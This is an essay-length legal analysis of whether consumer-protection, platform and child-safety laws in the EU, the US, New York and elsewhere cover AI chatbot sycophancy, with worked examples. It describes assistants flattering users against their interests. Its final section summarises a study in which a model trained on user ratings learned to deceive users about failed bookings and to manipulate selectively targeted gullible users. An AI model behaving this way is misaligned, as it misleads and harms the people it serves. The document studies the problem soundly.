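The evidence that flattery affects people's use of an assistant is also stronger than the evidence that it affects their larger decisions. People in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues said they were more likely to return to a flattering assistant, and OpenAI's users came back more often to the sycophantic test version HH. But people also return to things because they like them. The Directive requires the practice to have impaired an informed choice, so a regulator would need to show that many users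 would leave if they knew how little the praise meant. Ibrahim and colleagues found a preference for flattery, which suggests that many would stay.

The Directive probably does not cover the teacher's break with his brother. In breaking with him, the teacher bought nothing, cancelled nothing and exercised no contractual right, so there was no transactional decision to distort. His loss from the break may be much greater than €200, and the AI Act is the EU law that could in principle cover it, if the harm were serious enough.

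The Directive may not fully protect the saver who lost €80,000 on her camera shop. It covers consumers, meaning people who act outside their trade or business, and she was planning a business. In *Benincasa* (1997), a case about which country's courts had jurisdiction, the Court held that a man who signed a franchise contract for a shop he had not yet opened was not acting as a consumer. If a court applied the same reasoning here, she could complain about her private subscription but not about the advice on her lease.

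Since 2022 the Directive has required member states to give victims of unfair practices access to remedies that the AI Act doesn't offer, such as compensation, a price reduction or the end of the contract. The teacher might win only €200 and an apology, so a consumer organisation would more likely sue on behalf of thousands of subscribers.

### Whether a chatbot's words are an interface

Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online intermediaries, looks more promising for the teacher's quarrel. It prohibits online platforms from designing, organising or operating their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise materially impairs their ability to make "free and informed decisions". The decisions don't have to be about a purchase. An explanatory recital refers to practices that distort people's choices "either on purpose or in effect", so unplanned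 manipulation can qualify.

However, Article 25 covers only online platforms, which are services that store users' information and spread it to the public. A private conversation with ChatGPT or Claude doesn't fit that definition. Article 25 also wouldn't apply to an assistant with web search if it were treated as a search engine, because the law regulates search engines separately. The article could more plausibly apply to an assistant inside a social network, such as Grok on X or Meta AI on Instagram.

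Even there, a regulator would have to show that the assistant's words are part of the interface. The Digital Services Act defines an interface as any software, including apps, and a chat assistant has hardly any controls besides the conversation itself. A user who wants to cancel, compare plans or leave does so by talking to it. But the recital's examples concern how a platform presents choices, such as making one button more prominent or making it harder to cancel than to sign up. Treating everything an assistant writes as interface design would extend the rule from buttons and menus to the content of millions of conversations.

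It seems sensible to distinguish a particular opinion, such as "Your brother is exploiting you", from a consistent way of behaving. An assistant's habit of siding with the user works the same way whatever the subject, so it is closer to a feature like autoplay than to content. The Florida judge in Garcia's case made a similar distinction between defects in an app and the ideas expressed in it. No EU court has yet decided whether Article 25 covers such a habit.

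Article 25 also excludes practices that the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive already covers. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) calls this a gap the legislature deliberately left open. If a regulator showed that flattery on a social network kept people paying, the case would therefore fall under the Directive instead of Article 25.

### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

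On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed to replace the Directive with a regulation that would apply directly in every member state. The *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) would keep the Directive's general clause and its rules on misleading and aggressive practices, and add new rules on manipulative design. Parliament and the member states have yet to take positions on the proposal. The regulation would apply twelve months after it came into force. According to Eastmoney's *欧盟拟向“成瘾设计”开刀* (2026), the German government objected in October that the Commission had not sufficiently shown the need for a regulation and should amend the Directive instead.

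Article 10 would prohibit any business from designing, organising or operating an online interface in a way likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. This closely follows Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, but EU Internet Law & Policy Blog points out that it would apply to every trader with an online interface. ChatGPT and Claude would therefore no longer be excluded on the ground that they aren't platforms. Their makers could still argue that an assistant's words are not an interface, since the proposal copies the older Act's wording, which leaves this unclear.

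An annex would list ten practices that are unfair in all circumstances. Flattery, such as simply praising a user's novel, is not one of them. The closest practices on the list are presenting a refusal as the wrong choice and repeatedly pressing people to reverse a decision. An assistant might do both if it told a subscriber who was leaving how much it would miss their talks.

Article 17, on addictive design, is the rule written with chatbots in mind. *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) identifies two recent proposals, this one and the KIDS Act, as the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. Article 17 names autoplay, endless scrolling, streaks and certain AI interactions as features that can encourage compulsive or excessive use. Eastmoney, reporting on a leaked draft, describes the AI features as those that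 simulate a personal relationship to keep people talking. Businesses would have to let adults turn such features off.

*Digital Fairness Act* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the rule would cover features "designed, or reasonably foreseen" to encourage compulsive use, which matters for emergent behaviour. After the GPT-4o update, a developer could hardly claim that flattery bringing people back was unforeseeable. But Article 17 might not cover flattery that doesn't simulate a relationship, such as an assistant praising a spreadsheet in a professional tone.

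An off switch is also a poor remedy for sycophancy. Users who are tired of autoplay know it is running, but people who mistake flattery for an objective opinion don't know they are being flattered, so those who most need the switch would be the least likely to look for it. It's unclear what the switch would do, because training spreads the tendency through the model and it can't be disabled like a notification. A company could add an instruction to be blunt or offer a differently trained model, but neither is certain to work.

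The Commission considered having businesses turn these features off by default, but rejected this partly because it would disrupt business models and consumer experience. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), a policy adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, criticises that choice in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*. She cites the Commission's own consultation, in which 58% of respondents who supported EU action on addictive design wanted people to opt in. She also worries that companies will use the off switch as a defence even when the feature itself is manipulative. The text should rule out that defence, since a consumer who never found the switch has not agreed to the feature.

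The think tank ITIF (2026) objects to the whole category. Its head of European technology policy, Patrick Grady, says that the Commission confuses addiction with attention and engagement, and that by its definition books and television might be addictive too. His criticism of the word "addictive" is fair, and the evidence that flattery creates dependence is thin. The criticism matters less under Articles 5 to 9, where a regulator has to show a distorted decision but does not have to prove addiction.

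The proposal would also expand who counts as vulnerable. The Directive already protects groups who are especially susceptible because of infirmity, age or "credulity", which is relevant to flattery and has no counterpart in the AI Act. The proposal would add any misfortune or circumstance "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". That could include a recent bereavement, and perhaps severe loneliness, which the AI Act's ban on exploiting vulnerable people leaves out. Ordinary loneliness would probably not be grave enough.

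The Commission itself could investigate the largest cross-border cases and fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover. For children, the proposed KIDS Act would go further, and providers of companions and general chatbots would have to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies", according to Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*

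### Deception under US law

In the United States, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it and tests for unfairness and deception separately, so a practice can violate the Act by being either unfair or deceptive.

Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, a practice is deceptive if it involves a material representation or omission that is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances. A representation or omission is material if it is likely to affect people's choices or behaviour regarding a product. The FTC doesn't have to prove intent or loss.

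The easiest target would be a company's advertising. If a company advertised its assistant as a source of honest, unbiased feedback while its own tests showed that the feedback changed to match what users hoped to hear, the FTC could use those tests as evidence that the claim was false. The agency brought a similar case against DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it performed as well as a human lawyer. The company settled, and the FTC finalised its order in 2025.

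Without such advertising, the FTC would have to rely on the assistant's replies or on what the company left out. Calling a novel "luminous" is an opinion, and the FTC has traditionally not pursued vague praise that reasonable people don't take literally. But that rule developed for sellers praising their own goods, whom buyers expect to exaggerate. The teacher has less reason to expect exaggeration from a service he pays to assess his work. An omission case would depend on whether reasonable users already know that assistants flatter. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants seem to have allowed for flattery, at least partly.

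In July 2026 the FTC proposed an interpretation that could cover sycophancy, although it was not aimed at it. Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly* reports that the agency warned companies that they risk deceiving consumers if they "alter or steer" a model's outputs to comply with state AI laws. The agency sought public comment on the draft, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Seeks Comments On Alleged Political Bias in AI Chatbots* (2026). The FTC seems to assume that users expect undistorted answers. If so, training a model to say what users like to hear should be at least as deceptive as training it to say what a state such as Colorado requires.

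The FTC could distinguish flattery from editing answers to satisfy a state law, since the editing is deliberate and flattery may be a by-product, but its deception test doesn't depend on purpose. The draft could also make companies nervous about obeying state laws against flattery. They would have a good defence, because an assistant that flatters less gives a more accurate picture and so seems unlikely to deceive anyone.

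### Unfairness under US law

Unfairness has a stricter test, which Congress wrote into the FTC Act in 1994. The practice must cause, or be likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. The injury doesn't have to come from a purchase, so the test could cover harm to someone who stops taking medication after an assistant praises the decision.

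The FTC can find substantial injury by adding up small losses that would each fall short of significant harm under the AI Act. If flattery leads 200,000 subscribers to pay $20 a month for three months they would otherwise have cancelled, each loses $60, but together they lose $12 million. Risks to health also count as substantial injury. Emotional harm alone ordinarily doesn't, so the FTC would find it difficult to act over the teacher's lost brother.

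Whether people can avoid the injury depends on whether they see a reason to doubt the assistant. The company would say that anybody can get a second opinion from a friend, an accountant or another assistant. The FTC would answer that people seek one when they doubt the first, and that flattery removes this doubt. The FTC's argument is strong for a user in a manic episode but weaker for someone choosing a subscription, who can cancel at any time.

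Many cases would probably depend on whether the benefits outweigh the harm. A company would cite all the benefits of its assistant, but the FTC should count only those of the flattery. Both sides could use Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, in which a mildly sycophantic chatbot still helped people a little, but a more sycophantic one removed nearly all of that benefit. On that evidence, selling a mildly flattering assistant isn't unfair, but increasing the flattery to keep customers might be.

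The FTC has political reasons to be careful with its authority over unfair practices. Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) describes how the agency proposed limits on television advertising of sugary food to children in 1978. The *Washington Post* mocked it as a "great national nanny", and Congress cut back its powers. If the FTC tried to decide how encouraging a chatbot may be, it would invite the same criticism and a free-speech challenge.

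### What the FTC has done

On 11 September 2025 the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to answer questions about chatbots that act as companions. It asked how they make money from engagement, how they approve chatbot characters, and how they test for harm, especially to children and teenagers. The FTC can issue such orders for research without suspecting anyone of breaking the law, but the answers could show it which companies had measured how flattery affects chatbot use. As of early December 2026, the orders appear to have led to no published report or case about sycophancy.

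The FTC then opened an investigation in the summer of 2026. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026), which summarises reports by CBS and ABC, describes it as an inquiry into possible unfair or deceptive acts by OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. In October the agency subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. CBS News' headline, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, links the subpoenas to safety incidents, as does Washenko's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* (2026). Nothing made public so far connects the subpoenas to flattery.

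Even a successful case might cost a company little at first. The FTC ordinarily can't fine a company for a first breach of Section 5, and in 2021 the Supreme Court removed its main way of getting consumers' money back. The FTC usually obtains an order that sets rules for the company's conduct, often for twenty years, and can seek heavy penalties if the company breaks it. Such an order could be more useful than a fine in dealing with sycophancy, because it could require regular testing.

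Georgetown Law suggests another remedy, based on an FTC order that made Flo Health, a period-tracking app, tell users that it had shared their health data. An AI company could similarly have to tell people that they had received dangerously sycophantic answers, with specific examples. Such a notice might have helped people who made plans during the last week of April 2025, when ChatGPT was praising almost everything.

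### The attorneys general

State attorneys general enforce consumer laws that mostly resemble the FTC Act, and many can seek fines for a first offence. California's law allows fines of up to $2,500 for each violation. If a court treated every misled subscriber as a separate violation, a company that misled 10,000 subscribers could be fined up to $25 million.

In December 2025, 42 state and territorial attorneys general wrote to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, about "sycophantic and delusional outputs". They warned that such outputs might already break state law. They asked the companies to commit by 16 January 2026 to testing for these outputs before release, letting independent auditors publish findings without the company's approval, reporting incidents and notifying users who had been exposed to them. Several of the demands match what Georgetown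 Law had proposed a month earlier.

The letter is the clearest official claim so far that existing American law covers sycophancy. It isn't a ruling, and attorneys general often write such letters to get companies to change without a lawsuit. It also groups sycophantic outputs with delusional ones, although the two need different evidence. A delusional output may contain a false statement of fact, which fits the deception test fairly well, while a sycophantic one may contain only approval. Still, a company that received the letter can't easily claim later that it wasn't warned.

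Some state attorneys general have since gone to court. Kentucky's attorney general sued Character.AI in January 2026, relying partly on the state's consumer protection law. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, is suing OpenAI and Sam Altman, accusing the company of spurring young people to commit crimes and violence. Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models* reports that he wants a court to stop them from offering ChatGPT to minors and from developing models without outside guardrails. In *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, Calvert (2026) expects the suit to show other plaintiffs how to bring similar cases, whether or not it succeeds. Eight attorneys general also sued in October 2026.

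These suits are mainly about dangerous encouragement and the safety of children. A judge could decide them without ruling on whether it is deceptive to tell an adult that his dull novel is nearly ready. A case about ordinary flattery would need an attorney general willing to spend years pursuing a loss of $60 per person, when there are more urgent complaints about chatbots.

### Whether sycophancy is a dark pattern

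A dark pattern is a design that tricks or pushes people into choices they would not otherwise make, usually to a company's advantage. The designer Harry Brignull coined the term in 2010 for practices such as hidden fees and subscriptions that are hard to cancel. The anthropologist Webb Keane told TechCrunch in August 2025 that sycophancy is a dark pattern and compared it to infinite scrolling. Georgetown Law includes "manipulation via dark patterns" in its list of sycophancy's harms, and it lists DarkBench, a benchmark of dark patterns in language models, among tests for sycophancy.

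Sycophancy could be called a dark pattern because flattery exploits a well-known weakness, users often don't notice it, and the company gains when they return. But a typical dark pattern pushes everyone towards the same choice, such as keeping Prime or accepting cookies, while sycophancy pushes people towards whatever they already wanted. The company gains only from the teacher's habit of asking, whether or not he finishes his novel or speaks to his brother. Sycophancy is therefore more like autoplay than a hidden cancel button, so the Commission's proposed rule on addictive design comes closer to covering it than the blacklist does.

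A common objection is that many users want flattery, whereas nobody wants a hidden fee. Domínguez de Olazábal responds to a similar argument about social media that people can enjoy a service without wanting companies to keep testing ways to hold them there longer than they intended. That is true, but it doesn't show what users who want flattery would choose if they were better informed. Researchers could test this by showing people the assistant's praise for their work next to its equally warm praise for much worse work, then asking whether they would prefer to keep that assistant or use a less flattering one. If most still chose the flattering assistant, it would be hard to argue that they were being tricked.

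Companies can also argue that they didn't design their assistants to be sycophantic. Someone deliberately designs a hidden cancel button, but OpenAI instructed GPT-4o in writing not to be sycophantic. This argument works better against the everyday meaning of "dark pattern" than against the law. The Directive doesn't require intention, and the recital to the Digital Services Act covers manipulation "in effect". Both that Act and the proposed Article 10 also apply to *operating* an interface as well as designing one, and a company is still operating an assistant if it keeps running it after learning that it flatters people.

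A design decision may still lie behind the flattery, since somebody chose how much weight to give users' clicks and which candidate version to release. Georgetown Law would ask companies whether pressure to retain paying users contributed to the release of a model with known risks. If a company answered yes, sycophancy would look a lot like a dark pattern in the ordinary sense.

If the Digital Fairness Act passes, the Commission could add practices to the blacklist without new legislation, and flattery might become one of them. The wording would be difficult because everything on that list is unfair in all circumstances, and a ban on excessive praise would cover every assistant that is kind to a beginner. A workable entry would have to be narrow, perhaps prohibiting a business from presenting an assessment of a consumer's work, plans or conduct as objective when it depends materially on what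 the consumer seems to want to hear.

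## New York's ban on flattering minors, and related laws

New York has enacted a far broader ban on flattery, though it protects only minors. Governor Kathy Hochul signed bill S9051B on 28 October 2026. It forbids companies from providing minors with a chatbot that has any of twelve "unsafe AI companion features". The enacted text, New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), includes among these a design feature that generates "outputs that engage in flattery or sycophancy with the user" at any point in a conversation.

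To enforce this clause, the state's attorney general has to show that a reply was flattery, which the law doesn't define. The attorney general doesn't have to prove that the flattery changed a decision, hurt anyone or served a purpose, the hardest things to prove under the AI Act.

### Which assistants and users the law covers

The bill's title refers to AI companions, but its definition covers much more. A "covered AI companion" is any generative AI system with a natural language interface that "provides ongoing, adaptive responses to user inputs". The definition includes dedicated companion apps "but is not limited to" them, so ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all seem to fit. Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) notes that no court or regulation has confirmed this reading. The previous draft used the same words to define an "advanced chatbot", and the legislature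 changed the label without narrowing the definition. That history weakens the argument a company could make from the title, that the legislature had only companion apps in mind.

A law limited to companion apps would also have missed many of the conversations that worry its supporters. *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human* (Yanes, 2026) cites a study by the research organisation RAND in which 19.2% of people aged 12 to 21 had asked chatbots for advice or help when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed. The study's examples of chatbots included ChatGPT and Gemini.

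The law has three exceptions. Two are for chatbots that a company offers solely for customer service, or solely for "efficiency improvements or research or technical assistance", as long as they can't respond on other topics. The third is for systems that a business uses internally. The first two don't cover a general-purpose assistant, because it answers questions on almost anything. An algebra tutor that refuses to discuss other subjects might count as technical assistance, though the law doesn't mention teaching. A public school that ran its own assistant for pupils would have more difficulty qualifying, because the exception for internal use mentions only a "business entity". In the previous draft, that exception also included state and local government agencies.

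A user under 18 is a "covered minor" only if the company has actual knowledge that the user is a minor. By itself, this rule would encourage companies not to ask users their age. The law therefore lets a company provide the listed features only if both the user is not a covered minor and the company has used a permitted method to check. A company's assistant can't flatter a user the company knows is 15, or a 45-year-old whose age it has never checked. But if a 15-year-old gets past a proper check, the company has not broken the law, at least until it learns his real age.

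In *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, a May 2026 memo on an earlier draft, the state's main business lobby, The Business Council, argued that mandatory age checks contradict the actual-knowledge standard. The two rules are compatible, because the standard protects a company that checked a user's age and was deceived, but not one that never checked. It is less clear whether a company has actual knowledge when a user passes the check and then mentions her ninth-grade homework. The assistant has received the information, but the company would say that none of its staff knew.

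A company can accept a user's own statement that they are a minor, but not that they are an adult. It must offer more than one method of checking age, and at least one must either work without government identification or keep the user anonymous to the company. It must ordinarily delete the information as soon as the check is over.

### Penalties and the right to sue

The attorney general enforces the law and can seek up to $25,000 per violation, as well as damages, the return of profits and an order to stop. The text doesn't specify whether a violation is a single reply, a user or a design feature. For forty flattering replies to one pupil, the maximum penalty would be $1 million if a court counted each reply, but $25,000 if it counted the feature that produced them. A court could also order a company to destroy unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it, but that remedy suits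 the misuse of children's data better than flattery.

Nothing in the statute lets users sue. A New York family could still bring a product liability claim like the Raines', and might cite the statute as evidence of what a careful company would do.

The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, although that date could change. Bot Mutiny found a news report that gave 1 June instead, and a reference to an approval memorandum for the bill. In New York, such memoranda sometimes record amendments that the governor and legislature have agreed to pass later.

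### How the ban on flattery became broader

Senator Kristen Gonzalez introduced the bill in January 2026. According to the New York State Senate's *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Introduces Bill*, she developed it with the attorney general's office and Common Sense Media. Her first version banned outputs that "prioritize flattery or sycophancy" over the user's safety. It also let injured users sue for punitive damages and presumed that the chatbot had caused their harm.

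The next draft, New York State Senate's *S. 9051--A* (2026), dropped both the comparison with safety and the private lawsuits. The legislature may have been willing to widen the ban once only a public official could enforce it, since few companies would risk punitive damages over every compliment. The enacted law still defines "responsible party", which includes individuals who control a company's compliance, but never uses the term. The definition is probably left over from the version that allowed private lawsuits.

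Under the January wording, the attorney general would have had to identify a risk to the user's safety and show that the assistant put flattery above that safety. This requirement was fairly light, since no one had to have been harmed, but it made clear what was wrong with the flattery. Under the enacted clause, the output need only be flattering or sycophantic. Another item on the list still includes a comparison with safety, banning outputs that optimise engagement at the expense of the chatbot's safety guardrails.

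Lack of intent seems to be a weak defence. A company might argue that it did not design its assistant to flatter, so the flattery is not one of the "design features" the law bans. But the law identifies each feature mostly by what the chatbot produces. If the law covered only features whose effects somebody had planned, its ban on chatbots that promote suicide would cover almost nothing, because hardly any company would plan that.

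### Three replies to a pupil

Suppose a 15-year-old in Buffalo asks a general-purpose assistant about her essay on the Erie Canal, and the company knows her age. Her second paragraph uses two good figures to show how the canal cut freight costs. The assistant replies, "The freight figures make your second paragraph convincing." Flattery usually means excessive or insincere praise. It's hard to say what sincerity would mean for a language model, but this compliment fits the work and gives a reason she can check, so it should be lawful.

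The assistant would be more likely to break the law if it wrote, "I loved your second paragraph," because another clause bans outputs framed as the chatbot's "personal opinions", even when the user asks for them. The same earned compliment may therefore be lawful or unlawful depending on whether it is phrased in the first person.

If the essay puts the canal in the wrong century and the assistant calls it excellent and ready to hand in, the praise is unearned and the enacted law forbids it. The January draft would have allowed it, because a poor mark doesn't endanger anybody. The AI Act would also allow it, because the harm isn't significant.

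The reply "This is a good start" is harder to classify when the pupil has nearly given up on writing. A teacher could reasonably think encouragement is in this pupil's interests, but the New York law doesn't make the user's interests a criterion. A sensible court would probably allow the remark if the assistant then pointed out the wrong century, but the company can't know that in advance.

Finally, the pupil says she will climb a railway bridge at night to film a video, and the assistant answers, "That's fearless. Your followers will love it." Both the January draft and the enacted law forbid this reply. The flattery clause is useful here because the separate ban on endorsing dangerous behaviour covers suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, and drug and alcohol abuse, but doesn't mention stunts. If she planned to starve herself before a wrestling weigh-in, the attorney general could use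 both clauses.

Dropping the reference to safety therefore added very little protection against dangerous praise. The broader wording mainly affects replies like the one about the bad essay, where the harm is small and kindness is hardest to distinguish from flattery.

Another item on the list might reduce flattery more reliably. It forbids an assistant from using health information or personal matters that the user shared more than twelve hours earlier or in any previous session. Assistants tend to agree more when they have a profile of the user, so one that cannot use what a pupil previously said about herself should flatter her less. However, it also could not take her dyslexia into account unless she mentioned it again.

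### Rules in Washington State, China and California

Washington State's House Bill 2225, which also takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires companies that operate companion chatbots to take reasonable measures to stop the chatbots from using "manipulative engagement techniques" on minors to start or prolong an emotional relationship. The examples include excessive praise meant to create attachment or keep the user talking, imitating a romantic partner, and seeming hurt or lonely when the user wants to leave.

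Overpraising the canal essay would break this rule only if the praise was meant to attach the pupil to the chatbot or keep her using it. A company whose model learned to flatter in training would have a much better defence in Washington than in New York, because it could say that nobody meant the praise to have that effect and that it took reasonable measures against it.

However, users can sue in Washington, because a breach of the chatbot law also violates the state's Consumer Protection Act. That Act compensates people for injury to their business or property, so a parent could recover subscription fees much more easily than damages for a child's distress.

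China's interim measures on human-like AI interactive services protect adults too. The Cyberspace Administration of China and four other government bodies issued them in April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. Providers must not excessively cater to users, induce emotional dependence or addiction, or damage users' real relationships. They also must not emotionally manipulate users into unreasonable decisions that harm the users' interests.

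"Excessive catering" is probably the closest equivalent to sycophancy in any of these laws outside New York. But the measures list it together with dependence and damaged relationships, so catering may not be unlawful when it causes neither. If catering alone is lawful, a provider may let its assistant overpraise an essay, but not spend months agreeing with a lonely teenager that her friends are toxic. The rule on unreasonable decisions resembles the AI Act's requirement of a distorted decision, but has no express threshold of significant harm.

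The Chinese measures are also narrower than New York's law because they concern services that simulate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction, which largely excludes ordinary work assistants. The woman who lost her savings on a camera shop would have had little protection under them if she had taken her spreadsheet to a plain business tool.

California has put more emphasis on testing. Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, describes a law signed in September that requires chatbot developers to assess the risks to children, show how they tried to remove them and submit to an independent audit. The law also bars emotionally manipulative behaviour, according to LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. Audits suit sycophancy fairly well, because an auditor can measure how often a model flatters, whereas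 a regulator who reads one conversation may not be able to tell flattery from tact. LaCasse counts twelve states that had passed some kind of consumer chatbot safety law by July 2026, with considerable variation between them.

### Vagueness and the loss of useful encouragement

Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told Levy that several of New York's categories are broadly worded or undefined. She said it was unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". The US Constitution requires laws to give people fair notice of what they forbid. In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2012), the Supreme Court set aside findings against broadcasters over brief swearing and nudity because the regulator had not warned them that such brief incidents could break its rules.

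The clause on flattery covers some clear cases, such as calling a bad essay excellent, which would help New York defend it. Milder replies are harder to classify, but the law lets the attorney general's office issue regulations that could address them. She could define flattery as praise that changes with what the user seems to want while the work stays the same. Companies could test for that before releasing a model. Bot Mutiny had found no regulations by 30 October.

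A definition would not solve the problem of occasional mistakes. New York's law has neither the European Commission's exception for "merely incidental" manipulation nor Washington's standard of reasonable measures. Even the best model in the tests by Bhattacharjee and colleagues sometimes agreed when it shouldn't have, so no company can honestly promise that its assistant will never flatter a child.

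A cautious company might therefore make its assistant colder than the law requires, or bar minors from using it. The Business Council warned of the second outcome, saying the earlier draft "would effectively ban minors from accessing increasingly essential online and technological tools". The enacted version adds an exception for research and technical assistance, but that doesn't help with general-purpose assistants. Pupils who find schoolwork discouraging would lose the most, because they most need to hear what they did right. The attorney general is unlikely to sue because an assistant said "good start", but a company can't rely on that when deciding what to release.

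The sponsors have mostly replied by describing worse dangers than flattery. LaCasse quotes Gonzalez as saying that the law puts "real guardrails on how chatbots talk to children" after companies profited from offering them to underage users. *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Gonzalez's memorandum on the bill describes chatbots that simulate sadness when a young user puts them aside. Citizen Portal's *Assembly approves child‑safety AI bill, restricting certain chatbot features for minors* reports that Alex Bores, the bill's Assembly sponsor, argued that companies which can't make chatbots safe for children shouldn't offer them to children.

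Bores's argument is a good answer to companies that say they can't stop a chatbot from encouraging suicide. It is less convincing when the chatbot has only overpraised an essay, because it assumes that such praise makes a chatbot unsafe. The bill's expert supporters included more than 300 New York mental health practitioners, according to the Tech Oversight Project (2026), which campaigned for it. But they endorsed a list of twelve features, and flattery was not the one the bill's supporters emphasised. Bot Mutiny points out that the governor's press release doesn't mention flattery.

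### Free speech

Nobody appears to have challenged S9051B in court by early December 2026. A challenge would be unsurprising, since the technology trade association NetChoice sued New York over two other online laws in November. One suit concerns compulsory warning messages on websites, which NetChoice says would force the sites to speak for the state (Foster, 2026, *NetChoice Sues New York*). The other concerns the SAFE for Kids Act, which restricts personalised feeds and overnight alerts for children. NetChoice argues that the act violates the First Amendment (Dickerson, 2026, *NetChoice sues N.Y, Vermont over kids’ online laws*).

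A First Amendment challenge to the flattery clause would probably start by arguing that the clause restricts replies based on their content. If a court accepted that a chatbot's answers are speech, it would probably apply strict scrutiny, under which the state must show that a restriction serves a compelling interest and that no less restrictive measure would work. The Florida judge in Garcia's case left open whether such answers are speech.

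In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to children. California relied on studies that showed a correlation between the games and aggression, but the Court wanted evidence that the games caused harm. New York would have a similar problem, because the main experiments on flattery did not focus on children.

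The broad wording would make this problem worse. The legislature spared the attorney general from having to prove harm in each case, but the state would have to justify a ban that covers harmless flattery. The January draft would have been easier to defend because it applied only where a child's safety was at stake.

New York would reply that it is regulating a faulty product, not an opinion. It would argue that an assistant that calls every essay excellent expresses no view about essays, and that the law applies whichever opinions the user wants confirmed. This is a good argument, and the words "design features" support it. It is stronger against persistent flattery than against one generous reply, so the state would be wise to choose a first case that involves persistent flattery. If a court rejected the argument, it could strike down the flattery clause alone, because the law provides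 that the rest remains in force if one part is invalid.

### Age checks for adults

The law also affects adults who have not proved their age. *New York’s AI chatbot law could change how adults use AI, too* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that companies must either remove the listed features for New York users or establish that the people who want them are adults. Some adults will object to showing identification or having their faces scanned to use a chatbot as they did before.

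Adults have little reason to object to the flattery clause alone. An adult who skips the age check should get an assistant that flatters less, and many would be better off with one. But the same assistant couldn't give personal opinions or use what they told it about their health the day before. Those losses are more serious, especially for someone managing a long illness.

In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring pornographic websites to check users' ages. The Court applied a more lenient test than strict scrutiny because states may keep children from seeing sexual material that is obscene for them, and age checks are an ordinary way to do that. New York could use the ruling to defend its rules on sexually explicit chats. The ruling would be less useful for defending the ban on flattery, because no court has held that states may generally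 keep praise from children.

NetChoice's suit over the SAFE for Kids Act could affect these checks because the chatbot law borrows that Act's rules on proving age. Those rules take effect on 25 January 2027, according to *NetChoice sues to block New York’s social media feed rules* (2026). The chatbot law has its own requirements for when they are not in force, so chatbot companies would have to check ages in the first weeks of January, and would still have to if a judge blocked the social media rules. But if the judge held that compulsory age checks violate adults' rights, the companies could use the same reasoning in their own suit.

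### Federal efforts to override state laws

Congress could override New York's law, but Levy reports that Congress had done little to regulate AI by the time Hochul signed the bill. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. President Trump has since warned states not to regulate AI, and in December 2025 he issued an executive order directing the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also put some federal broadband funding at risk for states whose laws the administration considers onerous.

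An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so companies must obey New York's law unless Congress overrides it or a court blocks it. The order also directed officials to draft legislation that would override state AI laws but exempt child-safety protections. New York's law is presented as such a protection, though opponents could argue that age checks on adults go beyond child safety. The order's instructions to the task force contain no similar exemption for child-safety laws.

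## Who bears the intent when flattery emerges from training

New York's attorney general doesn't have to prove that anyone intended an assistant to flatter children. A Texas law on AI manipulation does require proof of intent, and the EU's ban still contains the word "purposefully". Under laws like the Texas and EU ones, a company can argue that the flattery came out of training and that nobody planned it.

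### An experiment in which nobody asked for manipulation

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a model to please its users, without instructing it to manipulate them, and studied what it learned. They began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that already behaved well in nearly all of their test conversations. In each round of training, the model talked to users simulated by other language models. These users gave some conversations a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the training algorithm made well-rated kinds of reply more likely.

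The conversations covered four situations. Some users told a therapy chatbot about a temptation, such as taking drugs, and liked replies that supported it. Others wondered whether to try something harmful for the first time, asked about politics, or wanted to book a ticket through a tool whose failures they couldn't see. Within a few rounds of training, the model was encouraging therapy users to give in, agreeing with extreme political views and telling people that failed bookings had gone through. The researchers found similar behaviour in larger models from Google's Gemma 2 family.

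Many real people would presumably give a bad rating to a therapist who recommended drugs, so the researchers reran the therapy conversations with only a small share of "gameable" users, whose approval the model could win through harmful encouragement. Short background descriptions hinted that these users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and that the others were independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage those users and to give everyone else appropriate advice. It did so even when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility.

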